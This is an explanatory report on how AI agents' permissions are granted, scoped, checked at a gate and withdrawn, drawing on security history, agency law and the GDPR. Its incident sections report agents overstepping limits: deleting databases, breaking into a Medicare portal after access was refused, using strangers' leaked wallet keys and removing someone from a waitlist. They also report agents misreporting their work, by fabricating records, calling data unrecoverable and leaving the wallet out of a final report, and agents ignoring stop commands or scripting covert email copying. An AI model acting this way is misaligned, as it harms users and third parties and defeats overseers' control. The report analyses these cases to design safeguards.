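# Intent and Permission in AI Agents: How Consent Is Scoped, Kept Current and Withdrawn

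## Intent, recommendation and permission: the terms and where they come from

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses steps toward a goal that a person has set, and ordinary program code carries them out. People use agents to book travel, answer email, edit software and pay invoices. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a report by Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues on a workshop of thirty specialists, describes a shift toward systems that plan and execute longer chains of work with less human oversight.

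An agent that acts for someone needs that person's permission. Designers and users easily mistake other things for permission, because an agent can correctly identify what the person wants, have a sensible plan for getting it and hold the password without being permitted to act. Distinguishing these requires a small set of terms, many of them decades old and borrowed from computer security.

### From text to effect

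A language model produces only text. To let that text trigger actions, developers connect the model to a second program, often called a harness, and give the model a list of tools. These are named functions such as "search flights" or "buy ticket", each with a description of the details it needs. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format (buy ticket, this flight, one passenger, saved card), the harness detects it, attaches the credential the airline's server requires and sends the request. The server charges the card and issues the ticket. The harness then adds the server's reply to the model's input, and the model picks the next step.

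Such a request is a *tool call*. Until the harness forwards it, the call is only text, which the harness can discard without consequence. Once forwarded, the call may have an *effect*, a lasting change outside the agent such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. The user may see little of this. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can select the tool automatically and fill in details that the user never looked at.

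### One trip, five separate things

Suppose a user called Ruth types to her assistant agent, "Sort out my trip to Lisbon." The agent can read her email and calendar and log in to a travel site that has her credit card on file. Ruth is the *principal*, the person or organisation an agent acts for and whose permission counts.

Her sentence is the *stated intent*, what the principal said she wants. It leaves much open, including whether "sort out" means buy or only look into. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point with a similar instruction, "Handle my travel". That instruction does not specify a spending limit, which airports are acceptable, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, or who may see the traveller's identity documents.

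The agent fills some of the gaps with *inferred intent*, which is what the system concludes the principal wants, based on her words, history or context. Ruth's calendar shows a conference from 12 to 14 May, and her old bookings suggest that she likes to fly in the evening before. Even a good guess may be wrong, for instance if she means to bring her daughter this time and stay the weekend.

Next the agent proposes a non-refundable flight at €240 and a hotel near the venue at €130 a night. This is a *recommendation*, an action the agent proposes. It does not give the agent permission to act, however good the reasons for it are. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) makes this a design rule for agents that handle money. The agent must write its proposal into a structured record with details such as the amount and recipient. A separate, deterministic decision record then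 settles whether the action may go ahead, and the agent's explanation carries no authority.

*Access* is what the agent's credentials and tools technically let it do. Ruth's login would let the agent buy a €4,000 first-class seat or cancel the holiday she has booked for August, though nobody decided that it may do either. *Authority* is narrower. It is a grant (a recorded permission) that is in force now and covers the exact action the agent is about to take. Most people would say that Ruth's first message permits a search, but it is much less clear that it permits a purchase. If she answers "Yes, book that flight", the agent has authority to book the flight but not the hotel.

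Any of the five can be present without the others. If Ruth has two Lisbon trips in her calendar, the agent has her stated intent but cannot yet infer which trip she means. If an email shows that a Lisbon conference has accepted her talk, the agent may infer that she wants to go before she has asked for anything. It may recommend a sleeper train that none of its tools can book. The saved card gives it access even when nobody wants a trip. If her employer's policy lets the agent rebook any flight that an airline cancels, it has authority to act on an overnight cancellation while Ruth is asleep and has expressed no wish. If she approves a ticket on an airline where the agent has no account, it has authority without access.

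Researchers define these terms slightly differently, and the meaning of "intent" varies the most. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* uses it for the request as the user expressed it, the software's interpretation of that request, and the part of that interpretation that existing policy permits. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) bases its trusted specification on the organisation's policies, the agent's assigned role and the developer's design, and excludes the user's own intent. Under that scheme, Ruth's request has to fit her employer's travel rules and cannot change them. In the finance design, an "intent" is the action the agent proposes, in other words a recommendation.

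Most of this work separates whether a user wants an action from whether the agent may take it, and this distinction matters more than the labels. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, uses "intent alignment" for the aim that an agent's actions should follow the user's goals and values. It treats permissions as a mechanism of the system that sometimes has to work against that aim. An agent might correctly infer that Ruth would love the sea-view suite, but it should still be unable to book it if the price is above the €130 a night she approved.

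*Bounded Agents* (2026) formalizes the relation between intent and permission. Let Ψ be the task that the person starting a session declares in advance, with permitted resources R(Ψ) and permitted action types A(Ψ), and let S be the scope of the agent's permission, with R(S) and A(S). If R(Ψ) ⊆ R(S) and A(Ψ) ⊆ A(S), then S admits every action that Ψ admits, so declaring a task can narrow what the agent may do but never widen it. The proposition is close to trivial, and it holds only if somebody makes sure that the declared lists fit inside the permission. It is useful because it establishes that intent can restrict permission but not extend it. For example, the agent may hold back after learning more about Ruth's wishes, but it may not use that knowledge to raise her spending limit.

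### Consent, grants and the gate

*Consent* is the principal's act of agreeing to something specific, as when Ruth writes "Yes, book that flight, up to €250." A *grant* is the recorded permission that results from consent or from a policy. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an identity standards body, notes that a grant records that consent was given but omits the reason for it, the conditions and when the delegation should end.

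The *scope* of a grant is the set of actions, targets, amounts, period and purpose that it covers. In this example, the scope is one seat on one flight for at most €250, for the conference. A *standing rule*, such as "always allow", is a grant meant to cover many later actions. *Attenuation* is the rule that when one agent passes permission to another, the permission passed on may be narrower than the original but never broader.

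A *stale grant* is one still on record although the facts, task or agent it was given for have changed. If the organisers move the conference to Porto, Ruth's approval of the Lisbon flight goes stale even if nobody changes the approval itself. *Revocation* is the withdrawal of a grant by someone entitled to withdraw it. Unlike staleness, it requires an act, such as Ruth writing "Don't book anything yet", and her message has to reach the system before it books the flight.

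A *gate* is a component outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates an action before it takes effect. To escalate is to hand the decision to a person. The *commit point* is the last moment when the system can still stop the action from taking effect. For the ticket, it comes just before the harness forwards the purchase. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) places the gate at this point, after the agent has proposed the action and before it affects the outside world. After the commit point, the system can at best compensate, for example by cancelling the ticket and claiming whatever refund the fare allows.

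At the gate, four questions decide whether the agent has authority.

1. Is there a grant? Ruth approved a flight. She never approved the hotel, so a hotel booking fails here.
2. Does it cover this action? If the fare has risen to €268, the purchase is outside the scope, although it is the same flight that she chose.
3. Is it current? The approval may have expired, or the conference may have moved.
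4. Has anyone entitled to do so withdrawn it?

The list leaves out whether the purchase is what Ruth really wants, and Bhatia and Neuman explain why that question should be handled separately. A check against rules has a yes-or-no answer that the system can confirm afterwards, such as whether the payment stayed under the limit. The system can't confirm a match with the user's wishes in the same way, because nobody can observe the wishes themselves, and a user who does not complain may simply be putting up with the result. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report the rule check as a pass or fail and the match with the user's wishes as a separate, openly uncertain estimate. The third question falls somewhere between the two. A gate can look up an expiry date, but it can detect that a conference has moved only if another part of the system reports the change.

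### Where the ideas come from

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to process classified and unclassified material on the same computers, for users with different clearances. Its advisers worried most about a malicious user with a valid login and the ability to write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea of a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) adds that the monitor must also check the kind of use, so permission to read a file does not include permission to write to it.

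The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson gave the example of a Honeywell system of the day that failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system, which took over for tasks such as input and output, ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

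The gate comes from the reference monitor, which must be small enough to test exhaustively. That requirement alone is a good reason to keep the gate outside the model, since nobody can exhaustively test a network with billions of parameters. Bhatia and Neuman also compare the gate to a reference monitor, and they take it as settled that a model should not authorise its own actions. But the original monitor checked a program's actions against everything its user was allowed to do, so an agent holding all of Ruth's rights would pass even if it cancelled her August holiday against her wishes.

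Saltzer and Schroeder set a tighter standard in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. An agent booking one flight, for example, does not need the right to cancel others. Under *complete mediation*, a system must check every access to every object for authority. They were therefore wary of the common shortcut of remembering the result of an earlier check, because if authority changes later, the remembered result is wrong until someone updates it. An agent that checks Ruth's approval on Monday and buys on Thursday without checking again has the same weakness. They also wanted the absence of permission to mean refusal, so a gate that finds no grant should block the action.

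This report follows the law of agency in using "principal" for the one who gives authorisations, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's older glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives them.

Least privilege is hard to apply when a program draws privileges from more than one place. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given the company's compiler, a program that translates source code, a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that directory, but the operating system checked only the compiler's licence, so the debugging output overwrote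 the billing information.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's own rights to write the debugging output, but had no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred a different remedy, the *capability*, a token that both identifies a particular file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user who had no token for the billing file could not give it one for that file.

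Ruth's agent is in the compiler's position, but it has more to mix up. It may hold her own card and her employer's travel account, and it reads web pages by strangers who have no authority over her trip. A gate that checks for a grant must therefore also check whose grant it is and whether the action relies on it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes a "confused deputy 2.0", in which someone writes text that steers an agent into an action that breaks no access rule.

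Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that it is difficult to revoke access after a check has succeeded. If an owner revokes access to a file that someone is using, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. Park and Sandhu made this problem central in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). They observed that in classic access control, a system checks before it gives access, and the access then persists with no further checks. Their *usage control* lets the system keep deciding whether to allow access during use.

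The letters ABC stand for what such a decision can depend on. Authorizations (A) are based on attributes of the user and the object. Obligations (B) are things someone must do, such as accepting a licence agreement, and conditions (C) are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day. The attributes can also change through use. In an example from Park and Sandhu, buying an e-book reduces the buyer's account balance. An agent's budget would work the same way. If Ruth allows €600 for the whole trip, a €240 flight leaves €360, so a hotel booking that was within scope before the flight was bought may no longer be.

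Usage control is the model for the third and fourth questions, because a system has to keep checking the answers for as long as the agent works. It fits best where access lasts, as when an agent may read a mailbox for a week and the owner can end that access on the third day. A ticket purchase can't be interrupted partway. Once the harness has forwarded the order, the payment is under way, so the system has to rely on the check just before the commit point instead of repeated checks.

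## What goes wrong when access or a goal is taken for permission

Users and AI companies have described cases in which an agent acted without the knowing permission of anyone entitled to give it. The agent usually had a working login, a goal from its user, or both. Most accounts come from the affected user or the company that built the agent, so they are one-sided, but they are detailed enough to tell which of the four questions nobody asked before the agent acted: whether anyone had granted permission, whether it covered this action, whether it was current, and whether anyone had withdrawn it.

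### The cases

In 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with a coding agent from Replit. He set limits and typed the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up 4,000 user records to cover the damage and falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) retells the case from a report in Fortune and blames an accumulation of steps that each looked plausible, none of which triggered a hard stop. That explanation only partly fits the case. Lemkin's limits were instructions to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Deleting stored records is a recognisable kind of action, so a gate that required permission for deletions could have refused it regardless of the earlier steps.

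A person watching the screen can't be relied on to step in either. In April 2026 another coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database (the live one that customers use) of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted thirty hours.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her own computer. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that this worked for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected her larger, real inbox, the agent started deleting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which replaces the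 older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits into the model's input. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end the program by hand. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete.

Yue had not given permission for any deletion, so checking the first question would have been enough to stop the agent. Nothing checked this, so her only protection was one sentence in the model's input, and when compaction removed that sentence, the agent still had its access. Her stop commands should also have settled the fourth question, although strictly she had no grant to withdraw.

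OpenAI disclosed a related case on 18 November 2026. After a context reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist text that attackers plant to steer them.

A Meta consumer agent, known internally as Hatch, had wide access from the start because it was meant to work across a user's accounts. In August 2026 a Meta employee testing it reported that Hatch had read their Gmail and then changed the password of an account at a health-tracking website, without consent. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* relays this from The Information, along with a test in which Hatch sent an email without permission and another in which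 it moved travel points into the wrong account. Many websites let anyone who can open the owner's mailbox reset a password, so access to email can bring control over accounts the user never mentioned. Meta reportedly responded by adding a "hard gate" that makes Hatch pause for approval before sensitive actions, and a vault for reset links and login codes that removes some of its access.

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, did give Muse, Meta's agent for consumers, permission to handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Muse accepted an offer, sent the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup for that evening. Robb's screenshots, reported in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, show that the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, received an automatic message at 9:27 that the seller was there, and left at 9:38. Robb learned of all this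 only later that night.

Robb had set Muse's permission to "always allow" when he first connected it to Marketplace. As SMARTmania reported in *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, this setting let Muse keep sending buyers messages from a prepared template, which contained the pickup address Robb had entered. He had expected Muse to ask him before it accepted any offer. According to Mint, Meta found no breach of its privacy controls but promised to make the prompt clearer.

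Nobody asked the second question, about scope, and the two sides would probably answer it differently. The setting's wording allowed Muse to send the address as a message. Accepting an offer also meant sending a message, but that message made a deal, and permission to send messages doesn't settle which deals they may make. There was a clearer breach with another item, when Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

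Sometimes the user could not have given the missing permission. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, but the portal blocked its access to some of the information. The agent then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

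Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The party entitled to grant access had already refused. OpenAI's staff can let an agent use OpenAI's computers, but they have no authority to let it read non-public files on a government server, however much the research needs them.

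A man in Australia asked his AI agent to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The agent discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list, as Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). This advanced the man's goal, but he had no right to take another customer's place.

### What the counts measure

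No one knows how often this happens. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, lists 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Mint dates that total to May 2026. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose the eighteen as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, so the total depends on its selection and on what companies publish.

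Other totals use other definitions. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges at least 80 cyber incidents, a claim no court has yet tested, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), which relays that report, most of the results are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. Kumari describes a study that gives an actual rate for one narrow setting, cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent. Agents in those runs had been told to break into things, so the rate can't be applied to agents that book flights.

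METR counts an incident if the agent knowingly took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, which is slightly different from acting without permission. The gym agent might not qualify, because it was pursuing exactly what its user had asked for. Muse might not qualify either, because it followed a setting that its user had misread. A count based on the user's intention leaves out cases where the user is satisfied but someone else is harmed.

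No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs in any of the 44 incidents, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But logs often help only afterwards. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September.

### Why permission has to hold at every step

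The cases support the general principle that approval at the start of a task does not settle whether the agent may take each later action. Each effect the agent causes needs a grant that covers it and is in force when it occurs. A grant that existed when the task began counts only if it still meets both conditions. Several separate reasons support this principle, some stronger than others.

An agent works out many of its actions only after the user has approved the task. When somebody asked for research on medical spending, nobody involved knew about the flaw in the Medicare portal, so using it could not have been approved in advance. Nor could the gym member have approved cancelling a stranger's place, since he did not know the booking system allowed it. People can approve unforeseen actions by describing a class of them, such as "use any published source", which makes a single approval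 far more useful. But whether a new action belongs to that class can be judged only once the agent has found it, so a check is still necessary at that point.

The facts may also differ from what the principal assumed, or change later. In July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data to use in local testing. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up step that emptied the users table. The project had the live database's address listed as the test database's, so the clean-up wiped real records. The job arguably included clearing a test database, but it did not extend to the live one.

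Another developer had given a coding agent access to a live database so that it could repair the structure. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database, and it listed the live one as the disposable copy, which the command can reset. According to the AI Incident Database, all 22 tables were lost, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. In both cases, the command's name gave little hint of its effect. A gate that goes by names like "clean up" or "compare" will let the command through if it finds a matching grant, but one that looks up which database the address leads to might stop it.

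Steps that are each acceptable on their own can add up to something the person never agreed to. Huang imagines a record of forty-seven approvals that does not reveal where they lead. Robb's evening is a small real example. Messages that give an address, accept a price or say that the seller is at home are all ordinary things to send to a buyer. Here, the first two led a stranger to come to Robb's door at night, and the third assured him while he waited that the seller was there. Robb did not know that anyone was coming. The gate must therefore compare each new effect with the scope in light of everything the agent has already done, judging eᵢ together with e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁.

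This is simple for anything countable. A running total of Ruth's spending is enough to keep her trip within €600. It is much harder when the danger lies in what a series of messages means as a whole, because no total captures that. The principle is still sound in such cases, but current ways of applying it are weak, and a check that looks at each step separately can approve every step and still miss the harmful outcome.

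The principal may also change their mind. People often learn what they agreed to only from its results. Robb learned how much "always allow" permitted after the failed pickup, when he went through the records with Meta's team, and he later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Withdrawing permission lets people correct a grant they misunderstood, but only if the system checks for a withdrawal before its next action.

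The last reason is that an agent's own reasoning can justify using whatever it can access. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was assigned to update a sample trading application and put a small program on Sepolia, a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It needed test tokens for the fee and could not get them from the free services, so it wrote code to try recovery phrases (the strings of words that unlock a wallet) that other people had made public. It checked 362 addresses and found a wallet with enough tokens. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* reports that the model considered in its written reasoning whether using the tokens would be unethical, concluded that the wallet seemed abandoned and that Sepolia tokens had no real value, and then used them. Its final report did not mention the wallet. OpenAI discovered the transaction on 25 September.

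Both premises may well have been right, since test tokens are not money and a wallet with a published recovery phrase probably has no attentive owner. But they show at most that the act did little harm. The wallet's owner had not agreed to anything, and the model's reasoning could not change that, because consent has to come from the owner. OpenAI similarly concluded that a model can judge an action to be low in harm and treat that judgement as permission. If good reasons were enough, an agent would gain authority as it got better at producing them, and the owner would have no way to refuse.

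People sometimes act rightly without consent, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. The permission comes from a rule that others set beforehand, and the doctor only judges whether it applies. An agent could be given a similar emergency rule, which would be a grant of permission with a scope set by someone other than the agent.

### What the law of agency requires

The law of agency governs what one person may do on another's behalf, and it has dealt with these problems for much longer than software has. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a widely used summary of the American rules. It treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents, so its rules do not bind Muse or OpenClaw. They are still a useful test of whether the principle makes sense for delegation between people.

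Agency law mostly follows this principle. Under the *Restatement*, agents have actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", they reasonably believe that the principal wishes them to act this way, and that belief must rest on what the principal has made known to them. The timing matches the principle, and the second requirement rules out the wallet case, since the owner had made nothing known to the model. Authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. The principal can revoke it at any time, even after promising not to, although breaking the promise may mean paying damages. There is an exception for powers that secure someone else's interest, such as a lender's power to sell the borrower's collateral.

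The law is looser in other respects, because authority extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If Robb had asked a human assistant to sell a keyboard, the assistant could have answered questions about its condition without getting approval for each reply. Grants for software could include incidental acts too, but someone would have to decide which acts those are. The law relies on a reasonable person's judgement to decide this, which a gate cannot exercise.

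Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, so anything the agent does between the principal's decision and the message's arrival is still authorised, and the principal bears the risk of the delay. The law does not protect a human agent who carries on after reading the message. Whether a stop command can reach running software in time is a technical question, but a command that has reached the system should count as notice even if the model never processes it, because otherwise the company that built the system would benefit from its own poor design.

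Two further doctrines deal with acts that lacked authority. If the principal's own conduct gave an outsider good reason to believe that the agent had authority, the outsider may be able to hold the principal to the deal. The buyer of Robb's keyboard may have had such a reason, because the messages came from Robb's own account. The principal can also ratify an act afterwards, and the law then treats it as authorised from the start. Although this permission comes after the effect, it is consistent with the principle because the choice still belongs to the principal, and an agent at the commit point cannot know what the principal will choose. Ratification also cannot restore a deleted database. Both doctrines determine who bears the consequences of an effect that has already occurred, which makes checking beforehand more valuable.

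### What European data protection law adds

Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time. Organisations must tell people about this right before they consent, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The process for stopping Yue's agent would fall well short of that standard if it applied to her case, because she started the agent by typing an instruction but had to run to another room to stop it.

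Under the same provision, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so consent is judged at the time of each operation, much as the principle requires. Withdrawal also cannot undo an agent's exposure to data. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card can take in the whole transaction history within a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. Permission may therefore matter most at the point when an agent reads private data.

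The GDPR supports the principle less than it first appears to, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data. A travel company may process Ruth's name under its contract to carry her, even if she withdraws her consent. The regulation also does not require new consent for every operation, since its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) allow one consent to cover all processing for the same purpose.

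### Consenting to a procedure

People often agree to a way of making decisions and accept the decisions that result. Savers hand money to a fund manager without approving each trade, and companies agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling before they know what it will be. Ruth could tell her agent to book any flight that gets her to Lisbon on 11 May for at most €250, and to leave her alone until it is done. If she means it, requiring her permission at every step seems to overrule her choice about how much to decide herself, even though the requirement is meant to respect her choices. The agent would also be nearly useless while she slept, and frequent prompts can train people to approve without reading.

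This is the most serious objection to the principle, and it is right that one act of consent can cover many actions, including some the person never hears about. But under the principle, each action still needs a grant that is in force when the agent takes it, and software can check for one thousands of times a day without asking Ruth anything. When the agent finds a seat at €240, the gate compares the fare, date and passenger with her rule, confirms that she has not withdrawn it and allows the purchase. If the fare is €268, the gate blocks the purchase or requests her approval.

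The reply is weaker when the procedure has no limits. If Ruth says "do whatever you think best", every action is within scope and passes every check. Huang, drawing on a Google DeepMind framework for delegation, proposes that an instruction grants a licence rather than defines a task if nobody can formally specify its outcome. That test is too strict. Ruth cannot formally specify a pleasant hotel, but she can still limit the agent by naming the city, the nights and the most she will pay. If an instruction limits neither the outcome nor the means, the gate has nothing to check actions against.

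Someone may also want a procedure that cannot be stopped later. A gambler who asks a casino to bar him for a year wants the bar to hold even on an evening when he begs to be let in. Enforcing the bar is compatible with his right to withdraw permission, because it only prevents actions, so nothing is done without his current permission. But if Ruth told her agent to buy the ticket even if she later said no, following that instruction would mean spending her money against her current refusal.

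A procedure can also affect people who never agreed to it. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, points out that some procedure always selects the outcome, whether it is a vote, a contract or an algorithm, and that this alone does not show that the people affected authorised it. Access permissions and default rules are evidence of who controls a decision, and he does not accept any of them, taken alone, as evidence of consent. He counts a decision as authorised when

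Σ sᵢcᵢ ≥ θ Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the stake of person i, meaning how much the decision affects that person, cᵢ is 1 if the person consents and 0 if not, and θ is the share of the total stake that has to agree. His axiom sets θ at 1, so everyone with a stake must consent. Suppose the gym member and the stranger have equal stakes in the place on the waitlist. The consenting share is then one half. At θ = 1 the removal is unauthorised, but a rule that asked for only half would approve it over the objection of the person who loses the place. Farzulla accordingly treats lower thresholds as departures from the axiom.

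An agent can't be expected to get consent from everyone its action affects. If Ruth needed such consent to buy the last seat on a plane, any other traveller who wanted the seat could block her. Everyday law avoids this problem by requiring consent only from whoever holds the right in question. The airline may sell the seat to whomever it likes, but the gym member had no right to give away a stranger's place. This rule is also easier for a gate to apply, because it can look up an account's owner but not everyone a purchase might disappoint.

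Muse is the hardest case for the reply to the procedure objection. By choosing "always allow", Robb consented to a procedure for answering buyers. If that permission covered any message from the template, it was still in effect at 9:27 pm, and checking for it before every message would not have stopped any of them. The permission itself had to change, and that night Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup.

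## Keeping the part that plans apart from the part that permits

Jason Lemkin's instructions in capital letters and Summer Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" were both limits in a prompt, the text that a model receives as input. A model uses its whole input to predict what text should come next, so an instruction such as "never delete anything" makes it less likely to generate a deletion. The model usually follows such an instruction, but if it generates a deletion anyway, the harness forwards the tool call because the call is correctly formatted and the credential works, and no step compares the call with the instruction.

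The same input also includes emails, web pages and documents written by other people, and agents can't reliably tell content from instructions. Hiding a command in such content to steer an agent is called *prompt injection*. For this reason, Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, uses the prompt to express wishes and leaves enforcement to the harness and the network. "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary," he writes. Lemkin's agent had no firmer boundary, because, according to UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*, a single credential opened both the test and the live database.

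Developers also train models to respect limits, which can make violations rarer. But Gangwar (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model after it did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks in internal tests. One unreleased model can't prove that training will never be enough, but a leading developer had not yet made it enough by then.

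The alternative is to let the model propose actions while something else decides whether they go ahead.

### The intent-governed loop

*Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* (Haryanto, 2026) develops this idea for fields such as finance, medical triage and city government. In one example, a company lets an agent recommend spending as long as the company keeps enough cash to last six months at its current rate of spending.

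The process starts with a mandate, which Haryanto calls an "Intent". A responsible person, here the chief financial officer, writes the goal in ordinary language and adds fixed rules that software can evaluate (runway_months >= 6). They also write guidance for doubtful cases, such as not relying on optimistic forecasts when the runway is short. The mandate includes an expiry date and the name of the person who decides anything outside its scope. The agent can't create, change or revoke the mandate.

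The planner is a language model that keeps no memory between calls, so it can't carry over a goal that nobody declared. On each call, it receives the mandates and the current facts, cites one mandate as its authority, and proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, such as "recommend a hire". It must also list the facts it relied on, where they appear in the company's records, and the rules the action is meant to satisfy. The planner never changes those records itself. If the gate approves an action, the gate turns it into individual changes, so the planner can't combine small, harmless-looking edits into something forbidden.

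The gate applies the fixed rules first. Suppose the company has $1 million, spends $80,000 a month, and the planner proposes a $500,000 purchase. The remaining $500,000 would last 6.25 months, so the purchase passes. A $600,000 purchase would leave enough for only five months, so the gate would send it to the chief financial officer, whatever the planner's reasons.

A second language model then examines any proposal that passed. It compares the action and the stated reasons with the goal and the guidance, and might notice that the $80,000 figure assumes a cut in costs that has not happened yet. This model can turn an approval into an escalation or a refusal, but it can't reverse a refusal or an escalation that came from the rules. If the outcomes are ordered by strictness, allow < escalate < deny, then

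final decision ≥ decision of the fixed rules.

This ordering limits the damage from a mistake. A planner that persuades the second model can still do only what the rules already allow, and a second model that is too suspicious takes up some of a person's time. If the second model could waive a rule when it found the reasons convincing, the gate would have the same weakness as the OpenAI model that reasoned its way into using a stranger's wallet.

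When the gate escalates, the planner has to stop, and the system sends the proposal and its reasons to the named person. In Haryanto's algorithm this happens even when the second model returns "deny", whereas the system discards any proposal denied under the fixed rules. A person can therefore reconsider the model's denial within the loop, but not a denial under the rules.

Haryanto requires four invariants, conditions that must hold at all times:

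1. *No orphan action.* An action may reach an operator or an outside system only if it falls within a live mandate and both stages of the gate have allowed it.
2. *No stale execution.* The evidence behind an action must still hold when the action goes out. If the evidence has changed, the system must work out the recommendation again.
3. *Mandatory escalation.* When the gate escalates, automatic execution stops and the named person receives the full justification.
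4. *No silent override.* The planner cannot bypass the gate, and every recommendation shown to an operator has a record of its mandate, evidence, checks and time.

The first invariant concerns whether a grant exists and whether it covers the action, and the word "live" rules out expired or revoked mandates. The second goes further than an expiry date because it also requires the facts to be current.

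The loop clearly defines what a system should guarantee, but it has not been implemented. Haryanto proposes test scenarios and measures, such as the share of out-of-scope proposals that get through, but has no results, so there is no evidence yet of how often a real system would meet those guarantees. He also leaves some mechanics open, including how to stop the planner from resending an old recommendation just before news of a change reaches the gate.

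### A purpose may narrow access but never widen it

Haryanto's mandates suit institutions that can write their rules in advance. Many agents instead use one set of credentials for a series of different jobs, and each job needs only part of the access those credentials give.

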